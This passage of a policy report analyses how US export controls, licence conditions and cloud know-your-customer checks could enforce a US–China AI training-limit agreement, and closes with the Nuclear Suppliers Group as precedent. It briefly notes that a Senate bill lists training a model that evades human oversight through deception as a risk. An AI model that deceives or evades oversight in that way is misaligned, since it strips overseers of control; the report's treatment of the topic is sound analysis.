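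Members introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it by late May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). It has gained support since, but it was still a proposal when EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported on Dutch opposition in late November. A similar law could give allies a deadline to adopt the limits in a US–China AI agreement. That would be a strange request, though, because the US has spent years asking the same allies to give up sales to hold China back.

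### Whether the United States may do this

The Dutch foreign ministry objects to the MATCH Act on the grounds that each country sets its own export rules, and it called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Under international law, a state can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do elsewhere. Neither basis gives the United States authority over a Taiwanese company's sale of a chip to a Brazilian company. The United States instead bases its claim on the product's history, but many governments deny that a product can have a nationality.

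Europeans made the same argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain and France told companies to honour their contracts, and a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. The Netherlands could probably resist this way again, but only if its companies were willing to risk losing American supplies.

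Defenders of the American position usually reply that using American technology is voluntary and means accepting the conditions attached to it. This is a good argument when the buyer knew the conditions, but a weaker one when BIS changes them later, as it did in 2020, long after TSMC had installed the machines. It is weaker still against the French designer in the example above, which may have bought nothing from the United States.

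Another defence is that states may act against conduct abroad that threatens their security. Most governments accept that principle for acts such as counterfeiting currency or plotting an attack, but disagree about how much further it goes. An AI agreement might strengthen the American case if the activity it forbids could cause a catastrophe in the United States. A ban on ordinary commercial training runs would be much harder to defend on this ground.

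The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the United States can refuse to sell TSMC new machines, spare parts and software. Refusing to sell is ordinary trade policy and requires no authority over foreign companies. The threat is enough to make TSMC obey an order even if Taiwan's government might question its legality. But a company can still face two incompatible laws, and under the American regulations, obeying either country's law does not excuse breaking the other's.

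### Tying the rule to an AI agreement

The United States would need little new law to deny AI chips to countries that rejected an AI agreement. BIS already claims authority over the chips, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the licence list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, allows controls that further US foreign policy or fulfil declared international obligations. BIS can also make such changes without seeking public comment first.

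BIS chose the five countries in November because of the risk that chips would go on to China. A country can reject an AI agreement without posing that risk, so the regulations would need a new legal ground for listing a country, such as its refusal to adopt the agreed training limit, and a way for it to get off the list.

The US has already made some export controls depend on another government's policy. BIS exempted countries from the Russia rule if they adopted similar export controls, and the zero threshold for lithography machines does not apply when the exporting country controls them itself. BIS could decide those cases by reading the other country's export law. Under an AI agreement, it would also have to judge whether a foreign government was enforcing limits on its own AI companies, which would require inspections or good intelligence.

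BIS could instead require a licence whenever an exporter knew that a buyer, in any country, planned a training run above the agreed limit. This would spare hospitals and banks in countries that had refused to sign the agreement. The rule might also cover chips that were already abroad, because the regulations treat a change of use within a country as a transfer that can require a licence. If so, a data centre that switched from weather forecasting to a forbidden training run without a licence would be breaking US law. BIS could have difficulty detecting the switch, because its officials abroad are supposed to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and the host could refuse to let them in.

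Limits on releasing models would require bigger changes. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a version of the foreign direct product rule for the trained parameters of certain advanced models. It treated a data centre full of controlled chips as the plant and the model as its product, so BIS could have claimed authority over a model trained in France. BIS never enforced this provision and removed the underlying category of controlled models in November 2026. Even if BIS restored these controls, the regulations generally don't cover published software. A company could therefore exempt its model by letting everyone download it, which is what an agreement on releases would be meant to prevent.

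BIS can both write and drop such a rule quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration abandoned it. Congress could make a foreign direct product rule for AI more durable by putting it into a statute, as it did with one for Iran in 2024. But Congress would then have to vote to restrict chip sales to friendly countries as part of a deal with China.

The United States would also have to decide how to treat China, which the current regulations group with arms-embargoed countries. Signing an AI agreement would not change that. Unless BIS rewrote the regulations, a Chinese company would still need a licence to buy accelerators that a Norwegian company could buy freely, even if Norway had not joined the agreement.

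## Export licences that set conditions for third countries

When a sale needs a licence, BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Granting it with conditions is the most useful option for an AI agreement, because a buyer that wants the chips may accept obligations that its own government has rejected.

### What a licence can require

An exporter that applies for a licence tells BIS who will receive the chips, where they will go and what the buyer will do with them. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. If BIS attaches conditions to the licence, the exporter must give them to the buyer in writing. The buyer then has duties under US law even if it has never dealt with the US government. A buyer that breaks the conditions can lose access to American goods, and companies that knowingly service its chips may be breaking the law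 too.

A licence for AI chips might forbid resale or military use, set security standards for the data centre, limit the number of chips, or require the buyer to file reports and admit inspectors. Some of these conditions already apply to sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now considers exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) lists a ban on military use, third-party testing and a cap on sales among the conditions. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, objected that BIS struggles to verify where such chips end up and how their owners use them.

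BIS can also approve a buyer once instead of judging each shipment. In October 2024 it opened its "validated end-user" scheme to foreign data centres, which could receive chips under a general authorisation. To qualify, an operator had to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

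Some conditions apply to the buyer's dealings with other companies. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the Biden administration negotiated chip deals in 2024 that required G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to adopt new security measures and reduce its partnerships with Chinese technology firms.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious set of conditions a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced accelerators to any country in the world. It then relaxed this requirement for most buyers, depending on where they were:

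| Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit for local companies that signed a certification |
| Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators |
| China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries | Licence almost always refused |

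The figure of 49,901 comes from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A buyer in a middle-group country could also order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence. These orders did not count towards the country's cap, and exporters only had to notify BIS of them.

BIS wanted companies in the middle group to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". The rule would therefore have used chip supply to keep well over a hundred countries below a certain level of AI development without asking for their consent. It came closer than any other American rule to what a US–China agreement would need, but it was meant to preserve an American lead and did not limit what American companies could train at home.

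Under the caps, a government could still have trained a frontier model, as the rule defined one, by putting its country's whole allocation in one place. CSIS puts the rule's definition of the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP, which 49,901 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach in about seven weeks. Several companies would probably have shared each country's allocation, however. The exception for small orders would have been a bigger problem for a strict agreement, since 1,699 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in two weeks.

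CSIS points out that the caps would have become more restrictive as chips improved. By the processing measure in US export rules, 49,901 H100s equal about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, so a capped country would have fallen further behind the leaders every year. But developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, by the end of 2027 a country could have used its capped supply to train models that would have needed more than twenty times as much compute when BIS wrote the rule. An agreement meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering its caps, which would be much harder to negotiate than a fixed cap.

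Data-centre operators could obtain more chips by accepting more obligations. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a universal authorisation to build data centres in middle-group countries. The holder had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for a national authorisation. According to CSIS, its allowance started at about 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, then rose to a total of 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

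CSIS counted 19 requirements for the universal authorisation, including rules on staff vetting, security in transit, record-keeping and the disposal of old chips. Operators also had to check their customers and notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model.

The rule's controls on model parameters applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS left out open-weight models, and CSIS warned that this would encourage countries in the middle group to develop open models to escape the controls.

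None of this took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced days before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule. According to Steptoe, critics had called the rule too complex and argued that it would push undecided countries towards China. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. The caps therefore never blocked a sale, and it is unknown whether companies in the middle group would have accepted the terms or looked for other suppliers.

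### Deals with governments and packages for export

The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. According to Egan, it announced partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 before settling the security terms. Fudan University reports that the Commerce Department authorised the first large exports that November, of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in those countries. That is a small fraction of the 500,000 chips a year planned for the UAE alone, so the UAE had good reason to comply with the terms while it waited for the rest.

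The UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. A joint scheme with China could hardly keep the Huawei condition, because Beijing would be helping to enforce licences that pushed a Chinese company out of foreign markets.

In early March 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS was drafting a worldwide rule under which the terms of a licence would depend on how much computing power the buyer wanted. Orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced the lightest review. Larger projects would have needed American approval before the exporter could apply for a licence. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s, its government would have had to give security assurances, and the company would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

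The lightest category would have been too generous for a strict agreement, because 1,000 GB300s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. But the general design would suit an agreement well, because a limit on training is a limit on the amount of computing used, and this kind of rule would have focused officials' attention on the few buyers able to exceed a high limit. Fudan University's analysts expected the draft to bring American inspectors and location tracking into foreign data centres, but they inferred this from existing US practice and bills in Congress.

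The administration withdrew the draft on March 13, after a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's views. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the rule could help stop the technology from spreading. But he thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted to use licences as "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than to protect security. An AI agreement would also use licences as leverage, so it would have to overcome the same suspicion.

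Three days later the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, and the Commerce Secretary chooses which receive government backing. The program promotes sales and does not itself limit anyone's use of AI, but it could help an agreement indirectly. A country that bought its data centres, models and security as one American package would find them harder to replace than a shipment of chips, and would have more to lose by breaking the terms.

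### The November 2026 rule

BIS returned to restrictions with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to China. The rule also covers data centres worldwide that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

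Because American-owned buyers are exempt from the five-country requirement, Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. This gives American companies a commercial advantage. It also leaves more of the region's chips with owners that the US government could order to respect a training limit without needing a licence condition.

The rule also contains a threat to governments. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. For an AI agreement, this threat may be a more useful precedent than the licence requirement. A similar rule could threaten countries that tolerate forbidden training runs, and import restrictions could hurt even a government that cares little about AI chips.

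According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so the Treasury is now involved in both the negotiations and the licences that might enforce their result. BIS could still revise the rule. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

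### Limits on training and release

No export licence is publicly known to have limited the size of the models a buyer could train or to have stopped a buyer from releasing one. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so the deals with the Gulf states might contain such a condition, but neither government has mentioned it.

The nearest published example is the certification that the AI Diffusion Rule required from buyers in the 18 allied countries. They had to promise not to rent computing power to companies from outside the group in amounts large enough to train one of the controlled models, unless BIS gave permission. A French company that signed could still have trained a model of any size itself. Operators also had to notify the authorities about advanced training runs, but they could go ahead after giving notice.

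BIS could turn the certification into a training limit by changing a few words. The buyer would promise not to use the chips, or let anyone else use them, for a training run above the agreed size. American and Chinese companies would be under the same limit, so this promise would be easier to defend than the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted other countries but not American companies. Checking whether the buyer keeps the promise would be harder than rewording the certification.

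### What inspectors can check after delivery

Conditions on the chips themselves are the easiest to check. An inspector can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the sales records and see whether the buyer has moved or resold any. Members of Congress introduced bills in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would reduce the need for inspections. Security standards are also fairly easy to audit, although a data centre may relax them once the inspectors leave.

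Checking what the chips compute is much harder. A forbidden run might last only a few weeks, so an inspector who came once a year would probably miss it. Complete logs would include the run, but the operator keeps the logs and could leave it out. From outside the building, training can look much like heavy use of finished models. Inspectors would need continuous access to records that the operator could not alter, and few companies would let a foreign government see that much of their work.

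The two governments could instead limit the number of chips, which inspectors can count. To keep a country from completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, they would have to limit it to about 6,300 H100s, an eighth of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. To prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would have to be about 63 chips, which fit in eight ordinary AI servers. Caps are therefore a plausible way to enforce a high training limit, but enforcing a low one would deprive universities and hospitals of chips they need for harmless work.

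A licence condition that bans releasing open-weight models needs no inspections, because anyone can see when a company publishes one. But by then thousands of people may have copied the model, and cutting off the company's future chips would punish it without undoing the release. The condition could still deter a company that planned to stay in business and needed more chips to do so.

### How long the leverage lasts

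Once a buyer has installed its chips, the main threat left is to withhold future chips. BIS uses this threat in the November rule, which gives data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has been reluctant to order operators to switch off chips they already have. When it confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences, it let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

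The threat of losing access to new chips is serious for a company that competes with the leaders. CSIS cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, which would make a four-year-old chip less than a quarter as fast as a new one. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and many customers want newer chips before then. A commercial operator that lost its supply would therefore be in trouble within two or three years.

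A government that only wanted to complete one forbidden training run could wait much longer, because old chips fail slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 8% of its chips in a year. At that rate, a country that started with 2,000 H100s would still have about 1,000 after eight years. It might struggle to keep the rest of the equipment running without spare parts and software support, but it could take parts from the broken machines.

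Smaller, regular deliveries would preserve more leverage over buyers than one large sale. The AI Diffusion Rule spread its national authorisations unevenly over three years. An operator that had bought its full allowance by the end of 2026 could expect only 50,000 more H100-equivalents in 2027, down from 170,000 in 2026, so it would have had less to lose by breaking the rules that year. The two governments could avoid this by promising larger deliveries later. They could also let operators rent chips instead of owning them, since a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day.

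## Cloud providers and customer checks

A developer can train a model on rented AI chips without ever taking delivery of them. It opens an account with a cloud provider, uploads its code and data, runs the training on chips that may be on another continent, and downloads the finished model. Export rules apply when an item crosses a border, changes hands or is put to a new use, and for years BIS did not count renting chips as any of these.

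BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or the United States. The same gap would weaken an AI agreement, because developers in a country cut off from chips could rent them elsewhere.

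A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out, meters their use for billing, and can cut a customer off. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would take advantage of this.

### From proposals to a bill in Congress

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for AI computing in 2023. Providers would verify the identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose of customers who wanted large amounts of computing. They would also add up each customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of technical ways to enforce AI rules, none of this would require access to the customer's data or code.

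Heim and other colleagues went further in 2024, proposing that providers keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. They rated collecting basic usage data "highly feasible" because providers already do so for billing and to detect fraud. Both schemes remain proposals, although the US government has tried versions of the same checks.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The department could also have restricted accounts from a particular country if enough hacking through American clouds came from there. The draft relied on two presidential orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the later one, President Biden's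 2023 order on AI, which removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Biden's order had also required providers to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take at least 50,000 H100s. Ansari argues that the order showed that cloud reporting is workable. But nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a customer tried to hide something.

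BIS's licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China include some customer checks. The buyer must disclose who will use the chips remotely and keep out unauthorised users, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

Congress could settle the legal question by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips much as it controls exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Another tracker, Policy Soup, still listed it there in August, and no later action is known.

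The House bill covers any "foreign person" whose use of a chip could pose a serious risk to US security or foreign policy, so the department could apply it to a French or Brazilian developer. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a separate bill from four senators that would lapse after ten years, covers only the governments, companies and people of a few countries, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate bill therefore has the wrong targets for an AI agreement, but its list of risks that would justify control is useful. The list includes training a model that evades human oversight through deception, which is close to what many supporters of an agreement want to prevent.

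### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did, adding section 744.24 to the export regulations in its November 2026 rule. The same rule restricts chip sales to five countries. BIS said it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round its chip controls.

The section requires a licence for sending accelerators, or servers that contain them, to a data centre that will rent out more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It does not require one for the rental itself. The location of the customer's ultimate parent counts too, so BIS treats the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company as Chinese. Wiley Rein notes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not completely abandoned it.

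Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Norwegian data centre that plans to rent 300 GB300s to that subsidiary. Each GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the rental totals 18,000,000 TPP and Nvidia needs a licence. If the data centre planned to rent out only 150, Nvidia would not need one. But 150 in Norway and 150 in Sweden would count together if the data centres were linked, meaning the operator had networked them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Many cloud companies run their sites roughly this way, and Morrison Foerster advises them to check whether BIS might count their sites together.

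Nvidia needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the planned rental at the time of the sale, which includes being aware that the rental is highly probable. BIS also expects exporters, foundries and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. If the Norwegian operator takes on its first large Chinese customer a year after the chips arrive, the operator must get the licence, even if another company imported the chips.

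For data centres that were already renting out more than the threshold, the 90-day deadline falls on February 17, 2027. BIS will review applications case by case, but it is stricter about purchases. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS presumes it will refuse to license chip exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A Chinese subsidiary in Singapore therefore has a better chance of renting a large cluster than of buying one, and it can rent a small cluster without a licence.

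The section exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. These systems run on the same chips as other AI, so the provider can use the exemption only if it knows what its customer is doing.

The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because renting out chips there involves no export and no transfer within a foreign country. This is a large omission, since most of the world's AI computing power is there. The experts Tang and Tran consulted thought limits on overseas data centres were "quite doable", because BIS can make them a condition of exporting the chips. They thought access to chips in the United States would be legally harder to restrict. Either version of the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over that access.

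### What a customer could train below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s. It also equals about 200 GB300s, which would fit in three of Nvidia's server racks.

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption for a training run. At that rate, 758 H100s working with 16-bit numbers perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, which gives about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a customer just below the threshold could do more than half of that training in three months. Larger runs take longer:

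| Size of run | Time on 758 H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in MIRI's draft treaty) | 39 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties) | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the frontier under the AI Diffusion Rule) | 10.6 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could be up to twice as fast. If training has also kept getting more efficient at the rate Egan reported, a customer could now train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 on these 758 chips in about three weeks.

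The threshold is therefore low enough to keep customers from training frontier models but far too high for a strict agreement. It also limits how much computing a customer can use at once, whereas an agreement would probably limit the total used in one training run. A customer that stays below 12,000,000 TPP can keep computing for years without needing a licence.

It is not entirely clear whether BIS will combine the computing of all a data centre's customers from the listed countries or count each customer separately. Its summary of the rule refers to "companies" headquartered in those countries, which suggests a combined total, while its explanation refers to "an entity", which suggests separate counts. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold if BIS combines their computing, but not if it counts each customer separately.

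### What a provider can and cannot see

A cloud provider knows who pays, which chips the customer has reserved, how the chips are connected and how long they run. It can also measure their power use and the traffic between them. With this information, the provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done, without looking at any code. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs at least 280,000 H100-hours with 16-bit numbers at peak speed, and about 700,000 at 40% of that speed. A customer that has bought 50,000 H100-hours therefore cannot have completed such a run on that provider's cloud.

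A customer that has bought a million hours of computing time is harder to judge. It could have trained one large model or a thousand small ones, or answered questions from the users of a finished model. Traffic patterns help, because chips training a model together constantly exchange updates, while chips answering separate questions exchange much less. Ansari reports that software using signals such as power, bandwidth and memory traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that research weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise a run. It also becomes less accurate when a customer splits the work between providers.

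Even if a provider could detect every training run, it would not know what the models were for. A model of protein structures might help to design a medicine or a toxin, and the provider's records could look identical in both cases. The customer's code and data would reveal more, but commercial contracts usually bar providers from inspecting them, and some newer chips can encrypt a customer's work so that the operator cannot read it. KYC is therefore better suited to an agreement that limits the size of training runs than to one that forbids particular abilities.

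A provider could avoid some of this guesswork by limiting what unvetted customers can rent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the updates that a larger training run would need. They think engineers could build this with small changes to existing technology, though someone would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

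### Shell companies, resellers and split work

A customer that expects a refusal can set up a company with a harmless name in a country where providers ask few questions. Tang and Tran cite recent reports that customers linked to China have hidden their identities behind such intermediaries. The provider has to trace the company's owners to identify these customers, because checking a passport and a credit card will not reveal who they are. In some countries, company registers don't list owners.

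The headquarters test also misses companies that have really separated from their home country. If Chinese engineers start an independent company in Singapore with Singaporean investors, the company has no Chinese parent, whatever its founders' loyalties. The words "to or for" in section 744.24 would still cover the company if it trained a model on behalf of someone in Shenzhen, but the provider would have to find out about the arrangement.

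A large cloud provider may rent chips to a reseller, which rents them to its own customers, and the large provider may not know who those customers are. Section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect access", so the provider has to check beyond the first reseller. An agreement would need to make each reseller check its own customers and report their identities to the company it rents from. Resellers would dislike this because the large provider could then approach their customers directly.

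A customer could also divide the work among ten unrelated providers, staying just below 12,000,000 TPP at each, and use more than 7,500 H100s in total. The ten clusters would have to exchange updates over the internet, which slows training, but methods for doing this are improving. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would encourage secret, widely distributed ones, and that inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

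One response is to lower the threshold. Several of the experts quoted by Tang and Tran reasoned that if a customer could split a job between about ten clusters, regulators would need a threshold about ten times lower. Applied to section 744.24, that would mean a threshold of about 76 H100s. Another response is to have all providers report each customer's chip-hours to a central register. This could reveal that one company had ten accounts, but it would reveal a developer using ten shell companies only if the providers had identified the owners correctly.

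### Privacy

Lower thresholds would subject many innocent customers to checks. To find a single job split across many accounts, providers would have to compare when customers log in, how they pay and how they organise their work. Tang and Tran warn that the burden would fall mainly on university researchers, start-ups and ordinary companies, and less on foreign governments. Usage records could also reveal businesses' plans to competitors or foreign intelligence services.

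Supporters of the checks reply that frontier training uses far more computing than ordinary research, so a well-chosen threshold would affect only a few rich customers. Those customers already identify themselves to the provider when they negotiate a contract for thousands of chips. Egan and Heim's scheme also would not involve inspecting customers' code or data.

These are good replies if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, but they are much weaker at 10²⁴, where providers would have to check university laboratories too. Rules on who may see the records and how long providers may keep them would help, but customers abroad would still have to trust the American or Chinese government to follow those rules. Tang and Tran point out that stricter checks give countries a reason to build their own data centres, where KYC would not apply.

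### Applying the test to other countries

Under an AI agreement, BIS could rewrite section 744.24 so that it applied to companies headquartered in countries that had refused the agreed limits. If France had refused, a data centre in Norway would need a licence for new chips if it planned to rent a large cluster to a French company, or to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS could keep the knowledge standard, the rules on linked data centres and the treatment of later customers.

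The rewritten test might be harder to escape than the current one. An independent company in Singapore can avoid the current test because Singapore is not on the list. If the new list included every country outside the agreement, a French developer could escape the test only by moving to a country inside the agreement, where the law would impose the same training limit. But if the list left out a friendly country for diplomatic reasons, developers could avoid the test by moving there.

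The test would also affect customers with no interest in frontier models, such as a French bank that rented 1,000 H100s to detect fraud. Forbidding providers to host any training run above the limit, whatever the customer's nationality, would spare the bank. But providers can trace a customer's headquarters more reliably than they can tell what it is training. A sensible compromise would be for providers to ask every large customer to declare its training runs, and to investigate any customer whose chip-hours or traffic didn't match its declaration.

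BIS could make these changes for overseas data centres by regulation. For data centres in the United States, it would probably need a law like the House version of the Remote Access Security Act. The Senate version would not cover a French customer, because France is not one of its countries of concern.

### Chinese clouds abroad

Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also rent out computing from data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia and Latin America. If only American providers checked their customers, a developer they refused could open an account with a Chinese provider. BIS has some control over the American chips in Chinese data centres but much less over Huawei's chips. About 1,300 Ascend chips with the average speed of those Huawei makes in 2026 would match the 758 H100s at the American threshold.

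Beijing would therefore have to impose matching duties on its own companies abroad, with the same threshold and equally thorough identity checks. If the Chinese checks were looser, American providers would lose customers and the agreement would be no more effective. Beijing currently opposes the American rule, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed it, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

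Even if the two countries had the same rules, they would miss a developer that rented 700 H100s from an American provider and the same amount of computing from a Chinese one. To catch it, the two governments would have to compare customer records, and neither would want to give the other a list of its cloud companies' clients. Cryptographers have methods for finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the rest. These methods work only if both sides record the customer under the same identity, so they would fail if the developer rented from one of the providers through a shell company.

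Providers from other countries would need to have the same duties. The United States could make those duties a condition of selling the chips, as section 744.24 already does in effect, but it would have less influence over a provider that already had enough chips.

### A government's own data centres

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks depend on a provider that is separate from the customer and has something to lose by breaking the rules. A government that trains a model in its own data centre, or a company that trains one on its own chips, is both provider and customer, so no outside provider can refuse the job or report it. Ansari lists this as the main limitation of cloud records, which cover only each provider's own machines.

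One such data centre, the publicly funded JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 hours. Its operators know who uses it, but if Germany rejected the agreement, they would have no duty to tell the US or China.

For computing under state control, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory and sending inspectors to count them and install cameras. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The tracking and inspections could begin without new technology, provided the government let the inspectors in.

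## Earlier agreements that used trade to bind outsiders

Governments have restricted trade with countries outside agreements on nuclear technology, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ingredients of chemical weapons. The nuclear case is politically the closest to a US–China scheme, because the United States worked with the Soviet Union, then its main rival. The ozone agreement has the best record, since every country eventually joined.

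### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The NPT required its members to export nuclear materials and equipment only under safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the facilities and accounts for the material. But it did little to discourage sales of the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and it did not bind France, a major exporter that had refused to sign.

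That August, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger decided to bring the main exporters together and to approach Moscow and Paris first, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter but could become one, and by December it had agreed to attend a meeting.

France was harder to persuade. Its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of countries that already had nuclear technology, and West Germany would not take part without France. France joined after Kissinger promised that the group's decisions would not affect contracts already signed, that its meetings would be confidential, and that it would act only by consensus, which allowed France to block any rule it disliked.

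The seven founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) finished their guidelines in November 1975. Exporters would sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards, ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives, and show "restraint" in selling enrichment and plutonium technology. The guidelines were not binding under international law.

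The Soviet Union was one of the stricter members. Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that the United States sided with the Soviet Union in the group more often than with France, West Germany or Japan. Moscow had learned from seeing China use Soviet help to develop nuclear weapons. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed stricter conditions for buyers, which most delegations supported but the French did not, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British government file.

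### A suspected test site in South Africa

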